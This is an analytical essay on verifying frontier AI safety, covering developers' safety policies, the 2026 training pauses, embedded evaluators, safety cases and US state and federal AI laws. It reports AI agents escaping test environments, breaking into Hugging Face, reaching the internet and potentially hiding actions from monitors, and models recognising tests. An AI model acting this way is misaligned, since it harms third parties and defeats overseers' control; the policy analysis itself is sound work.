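Training a frontier model is more like making chemical weapons than biological ones. It takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a government could require developers to declare large data centres and send inspectors to them. Proposals for checks between states build on this. A trained model is more like a bacterial culture, because anyone who steals the weights can copy them quickly and run them in an ordinary-looking building. Inspection would therefore work best before and during training, and a treaty that began with finished models would have much the same trouble as the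 biological protocol.

Thresholds would also need frequent revision. The chemical treaty's negotiators based their definition of a plant site on the industry of the 1980s, and ICCA complains that it sometimes no longer fits because several companies now often share one industrial park. An AI threshold based on computing power could go out of date much faster, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

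Managed access would work for some questions about AI but not for others. An inspector can establish how many chips a data centre has, or whether a developer ran the tests it declared, without taking the model's weights. No equivalent of a sample from a reactor can settle the much broader question of whether the model is safe. AI companies also have secrets that resemble the drug makers' strains, since one stolen file could hold most of the value of what they spent on a model. They would probably want trial inspections before accepting real ones, and a mishandled first visit could do as much damage as the one at Pfizer.

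The chemical companies' motives for supporting a treaty apply only partly to AI developers. Developers could also support one because they want their rivals inspected. Trade limits could also give them a reason to, if the countries that control the supply of advanced chips refused to sell them to anyone outside the treaty. But the chemical companies had already stopped making weapons when they began to support a ban, so it did not threaten anything they sold, whereas an AI developer would be accepting limits on its main product.

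Governments may be harder to persuade than companies. American officials narrowed the chemical inspections to protect military sites and refused the biological protocol partly to protect biodefence. A government that uses frontier models for defence or intelligence would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, even if every developer agreed to let them in.

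## AI developers' own safety commitments

No treaty gives inspectors a right to enter AI companies, but since 2023 the leading developers have published safety policies that say what dangers they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. A company that keeps such a promise while its rivals do not is in the same position as the developer that verifies alone in the two-developer game, so these policies are fairly direct evidence of how competition affects a safety requirement. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both delayed work on new models for safety reasons, though Anthropic had by then withdrawn a promise that could have forced it to do so.

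### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the central pledge, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

Some of Anthropic's early rules were specific enough to show when it broke them. The first version of the policy called for tests every three months. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company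 can amend its own rules. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them that year.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge in anticipation of competitive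 harm.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

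Two conditional commitments have replaced the pledge. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
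- **All competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, it will do at least as much to reduce risk as they do, and delay if necessary.

In the two-developer game, this amounts to A promising to verify if B is too far behind to take its customers, or if B also verifies. Anthropic makes no firm promise for when B is close behind and skips verification, which is when competition is harmful. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first commitment may seldom apply. The second stops applying if even one rival is careless.

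The second commitment could still help, because a rival that expects Anthropic to match its precautions has less to lose by taking them. But Anthropic would need strong evidence of what every competitor does, which it is unlikely to get without outside inspection.

Critics answered that the old pledge had been unconditional, and that Anthropic could have made it depend on rivals' actions from the start if that was what it meant. Anthropic itself says the earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did, which supports the critics. The argument for the change also depends on the assumption that the world would be less safe with other companies in the lead, which outsiders cannot easily check.

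### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and also to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

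An example shows the reasoning behind the clause. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 per cent of requests for help with a poison, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that stops only 50 per cent. A poisoner will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter filters no longer prevent much harm but still frustrate honest chemists. OpenAI could relax them to, say, 60 per cent without making the poisoner's task much easier. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all relax their filters until they were only slightly stricter than the most careless company's.

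An outsider could tell when OpenAI had used the clause if it kept its promise to say so. Checking whether the rival's system was that dangerous would be harder, because OpenAI makes that assessment itself. Anthropic has a comparable procedure. When its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create, its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the decision, and Anthropic must explain how it compares with its competitors.

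### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training the next month, and again in September after another incident. Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November.

| | What the company held up | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Some training of its latest models | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
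| **OpenAI, September** | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| **Anthropic, November** | The first stage of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August. It used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own test environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. It fixed the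 flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's safety work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

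OpenAI may have stopped for reasons other than its published policy. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so harm had already occurred and some of the victims knew who was responsible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, which means that L in the game was rising.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since no incident forced it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and continued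 small-scale research. It also paused new frontier releases until it can better detect misuse. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements fall short in January, but it will make that judgment itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In one experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach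 dangerous capabilities. Over six generations, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while Amodei's proposed legal requirement would add 360 to 540 days.

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that no company can risk losing a day. They fit better with more detailed models such as Armstrong and colleagues', in which a leading team that knows its rivals' capabilities takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Six weeks is shorter than the few months that usually separate the top developers, and OpenAI's pauses were shorter still. Promising to wait until a model is safe would be a much bigger commitment, because nobody knows in advance how long that would take.

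### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for improving AI models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

The case for such access is that outsiders usually saw a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It also shows little about a company's monitoring, and the model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from this recommendation,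 but the timing of the Hugging Face break-in supports it.

Anthropic largely kept its pledge. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove material in a few categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

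This is a form of managed access, and it protects what chemical manufacturers wanted to protect. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess, and names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

In an earlier review, published in early November, two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, despite its chief executive's call for a slowdown. METR had seen internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed staff, but its report was heavily redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted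 that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could also show rivals how to speed up. The second reason is similar to a finding from the race models, that revealing capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI described the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention the pledge. His later essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic has also stopped short of giving full access, because even a well-meaning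 company has intellectual property to hide.

Access does not give evaluators power over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on what a company decides to build. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot keep a model switched off the way the Canadian regulator kept Darlington idle.

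### Safety cases for training

A developer has to do more to make a safety case than to admit inspectors, because it must argue that its system is safe. Safety cases come from industries where the danger begins when a product goes into use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) accordingly ties them to deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended them to development, including training, and OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026.

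Training needs a separate argument because the model changes during it. If a developer wants to continue a run for another week, testing today's model is not enough, because next week's may be more capable. The developer would have to argue that the model cannot get out of its environment even if it improves as fast as in any past run, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that someone could stop the run in time. The configuration mistake in OpenAI's September incident would have invalidated the first of these claims.

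Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far arguments of this kind are from proof. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Deliberate attempts to train it into models and a review of the actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

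The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. As an invented example, "unlikely" could mean a 20 per cent chance and "somewhat unlikely" 40 per cent, each for someone who began at even odds and saw only that line of evidence. If the lines are independent, together they reduce the chance to about 3 per cent. If they all depend on one belief, such as that the models cannot tell when Anthropic is testing them, they amount to a single piece of evidence and the chance stays near 20 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

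The valve controller's proof also rested on assumptions, but a computer could check every step from those assumptions to the conclusion, and an engineer could time the valves. Anthropic's report relies on expert judgement at nearly every step. It includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment, although Claude's own safety is part of what is in question.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the company's safety argument is good enough. The policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that prevent readers of the public version from judging its conclusions. The reviewer publishes an opinion, but the executives still make the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it would be better for third parties to judge the arguments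 of all frontier developers.

### Shareholders and safety

The people who decide whether to delay a model now also answer to stock market investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share offering on 19 November 2026. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, and that OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion in a recent private funding round, plans its own offering in 2027.

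Delaying a model's release is expensive when the developer's lead is short. If a new model would earn extra sales for three months before a rival catches up, and the rival's date is fixed, a six-week delay loses almost half of that advantage. Google gave Anthropic reason to worry by releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Legal experts told NPR that such pressures could cloud decisions about safety (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Anthropic's defence is its legal structure. Its board must balance profit against a social mission, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven co-founders, who each own a stake worth more than $20 billion, can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described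 how founders and employees might use this power to win a dispute over whether to hold back a model.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its delay. One morning's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, particularly as Amodei's essay announcing it also disclosed that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which investors may have liked more.

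*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can reward caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a careful developer attracts staff away from careless ones, which offsets part of *d*, the sales lost by verifying alone. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

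Selling shares also obliges a company to disclose its risks. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met nine months after removing the pledge that could have made the declaration very costly. This sequence fits GovAI's account of the old incentive, but Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition in the meantime, and its models had improved.

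The same prospectus warned investors that Anthropic's safeguards might prove inadequate. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a stronger reason to be candid there than in a voluntary policy. But securities law protects investors, so it can require a developer to disclose that a model is dangerous without preventing the developer from training it.

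## American AI safety laws from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

AI developers can rewrite their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since 2024, American states have tried to turn such policies into legal duties, which developers cannot change on their own. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws, and federal policymakers have been arguing over whether to override them.

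### What SB 1047 first required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and models with similar abilities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that March. Before training a model, a developer would have to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer would have to leave a margin for error and allow for changes that other people might make to the model. It would certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

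A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it protected the model from theft, could shut it down and followed a written safety protocol. The developer then had to test the model and could not release it while an unreasonable risk remained. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. A court could order the developer to delete the model after harm or an imminent threat.

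So even the first version did not require a proof. The positive safety determination came closest, because it was a claim that something dangerous was absent, which tests alone cannot establish. But developers made this determination themselves and could avoid it by accepting the safeguards.

Opponents of SB 1047 often described it as stricter than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts claims that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". The bill at that time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, although the jail penalty was for perjury, which requires knowingly making a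 false statement.

### What the amendments removed

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and moved its most important tasks to an existing agency. Developers no longer faced prosecution for perjury. "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, replaced "reasonable assurance". The state could impose civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

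The limit on penalties mattered most. Suppose a developer skips the tests in its protocol and releases a model, and nothing goes wrong for two years. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to comply but could not fine it for those two years unless the violation had put the public in imminent danger. The Canadian nuclear regulator, by contrast, could keep Darlington shut without waiting for an accident. Brookings reports that Anthropic requested the limit on penalties and that this change made the bill significantly less protective.

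The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still required developers to write a protocol clear enough for an outsider to tell whether they had followed it, and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, an auditor with access to unredacted documents would check each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would publish the auditor's report with secrets removed.

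The final bill also let courts consider how a developer's protocol compared with those for comparably powerful models when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. One careful company could therefore have raised the standard for all of them, but if every company was careless, each could have cited the others in its defence.

### The arguments for and against the bill

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noting that it created no licensing system. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain of this. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent him letters of concern.

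The bill's opponents included prominent California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two fellow California Democrats in Congress with long experience of technology policy, made the fullest case. They argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem, that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that experts disagreed even about definitions. If they were right, an auditor might follow every instruction and still not know whether a model was dangerous. This is the case in the two-developer game where no amount of spending produces real verification.

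Anthropic agreed that the science was young but thought the law could allow for this by requiring a safety process without dictating its contents. The final bill mostly did this by having developers write their own protocols. The immaturity of the science is therefore a strong objection to the original duty to exclude hazardous capabilities, but a weaker one to a duty to write a plan, follow it and report honestly on the results.

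Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that the bill could hurt small firms indirectly. It exempted the firms themselves, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and placed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting such a model. But legal risk might discourage large developers from publishing their models' weights, which small firms use to build products. Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions. Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the few regulated companies would gain influence over the rules and use it to protect their position.

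OpenAI's objections were more about competition. It warned that the bill would slow innovation, drive engineers and companies out of California and threaten the American lead over China in AI. Lofgren and Eshoo also thought the lead was not guaranteed. They added that a model released openly in another state would still reach Californians through the internet.

This last point is a good argument for a wider rule, but it does not show that the bill would have slowed American developers much. Neither letter included an estimate of how many weeks a developer would lose by complying. Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI and would have had the same duties, judged compliance feasible. The bill also defined developers by the models they trained rather than by their location, so a company that moved its head office but kept selling to Californians might still have been covered.

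Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is almost fair. OpenAI's letter does object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks, but most of it is about which government should regulate AI, and it does not explain why any of the safety duties would be unworkable.

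### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He thought regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

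Governor Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, which casts some doubt on his objection to targeting large models. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He may have been willing to single out large developers in a disclosure law but not in a law with heavy penalties. Even so, company size alone cannot have decided the veto.

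Another plausible reason for the veto is that California competes with other places for AI business. Newsom began his veto message by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Meta had warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. California would have borne much of any loss of business, while people everywhere would have shared the benefit of safer models. A country that passes safety laws alone faces the same problem. But Newsom did not give this as a reason, and no document described here shows that it decided the veto.

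### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted from a law

Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill's safety protocols resembled policies that it, Google and OpenAI already had, while some other companies had none. Requiring such protocols would cost Anthropic little and its less careful rivals more. Anthropic was probably not trying to keep out newcomers, because it noted with approval that the bill largely exempted smaller companies. It seems more likely that Anthropic wanted its large rivals to do what it was already doing. Either concern for safety or commercial self-interest would explain that position.

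Anthropic asked for the bill to drop penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and it remained uneasy about mandatory audits and court orders. These provisions were the most likely to make Anthropic do more than it had planned. But it supported holding companies liable for catastrophes, and argued that a law requiring them only to publish plans would let them get away with weak ones.

OpenAI said it wanted a single federal rulebook, so one would expect it to have backed a federal bill with duties comparable to SB 1047's. None of the three federal bills it endorsed would have required developers to show that their models were safe. By OpenAI's own description, the bills would have supported the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened the AI workforce. OpenAI also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, but favoring those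 is different from favoring federal law.

### From disclosure to outside audits

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to update it every year. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

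Lawmakers narrowed this bill as well. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that had caused harm. They also removed a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

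New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, the first any state has required of frontier developers.

| | What the developer must show | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, March 2024 version** | That it can exclude hazardous capabilities, or that it has safeguards | A new state regulator | The regulator | 10% of development cost, then 30% |
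| **SB 1047 as passed, vetoed 2024** | Reasonable care, a safety protocol and test records | The Attorney General, and the public with redactions | An outside auditor, yearly | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk |
| **California SB 53, 2025** | A risk framework, safety reports and incidents | The public and the state | State officials, with no required outside audit | $1 million per violation |
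| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** | Much the same as in California | The public and the state | State officials, with no required outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315, 2026** | Much the same as in California | The public and the state | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties in the laws that passed are small. A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer at the threshold of $500 million a year. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have faced a first penalty of $100 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat.

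SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. This improves on policies that a company can ignore, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The law's defenders can reply that it is a first step. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about risks that lawmakers can use in later rules. This is a sensible response to immature tests, provided that lawmakers write those rules.

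The Illinois audit will examine compliance with the law's framework requirements. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor must also recommend improvements and assess the developer's "internal controls", a term the law does not define. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a framework must address, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. An auditor can therefore object if the developer leaves one out or breaks its own rules. But a developer that sets a low standard and meets it would probably pass. Under SB 1047, the auditor would also have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

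The developer also hires the auditor, and the Boeing case showed how hard it can be for people to report bad news about a company that pays them. Two California bills from the 2025–26 session dealt with auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. Neither proposal required developers to undergo a check, but SB 813 would have rewarded certified developers by reducing L, the share of the harm they bear. If the certifiers had been lax, the public would have lost some of its right to compensation in return for little extra safety.

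### Washington's campaign against state laws

While the states were passing these laws, the White House and some members of Congress tried to stop them. The most direct method is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, in which he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Alan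 Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order's reliance on lawsuits and withheld funds partly supports his argument.

Federal pressure could still stop a state bill before any court had ruled. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill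 back.

Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. Before a court ruled, the state replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they cannot fully explain it, because other states resisted pressure. Connecticut passed a broad AI law that month over the objections of a technology trade group, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July.

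The administration offered a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, similar to those in the Illinois law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

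### Conflicting rules and the $600 billion estimate

Industry groups object most often to a patchwork of state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 2026 debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) gave an example. Some laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. A company can handle differing rules by following the strictest one, unless the rules contradict each other. Schruers added that small companies suffer most from inconsistent rules and might withdraw from some states, and that lawmakers must decide what an AI audit measures before they require one.

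His point about audits applies to Illinois, where auditors will have to use an undefined term. The patchwork argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and thresholds, and the laws' main duties fall on companies that can afford lawyers in every state. The age-verification example comes from online safety, a different field. The patchwork could still get worse if other states don't adopt the shared definitions and thresholds.

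CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without these laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax.

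Most of the $600 billion therefore depends on how far state laws slow AI adoption, and the figure does not measure what companies spend on complying with them. If the effect on adoption were half as large as Wagener assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, about $280 billion of the saving would disappear. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A rule that makes a few developers publish safety plans is unlikely to deter many ordinary businesses from using AI, so hardly any of the $561 billion can be a cost of frontier safety laws. A forecast of federal revenue also leaves out most of the harm that such laws might prevent, because that harm would fall on people and businesses rather than the Treasury.

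### The FRONTIER Act and the midterm elections

The main bill in Congress began as an attempt to trade federal duties on AI developers for preemption of state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks covering foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day. A year of maximum penalties would equal nearly three quarters of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, so the draft's penalties were far stronger than those in the state laws.

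In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, objected that it would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the override, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state protections in court.

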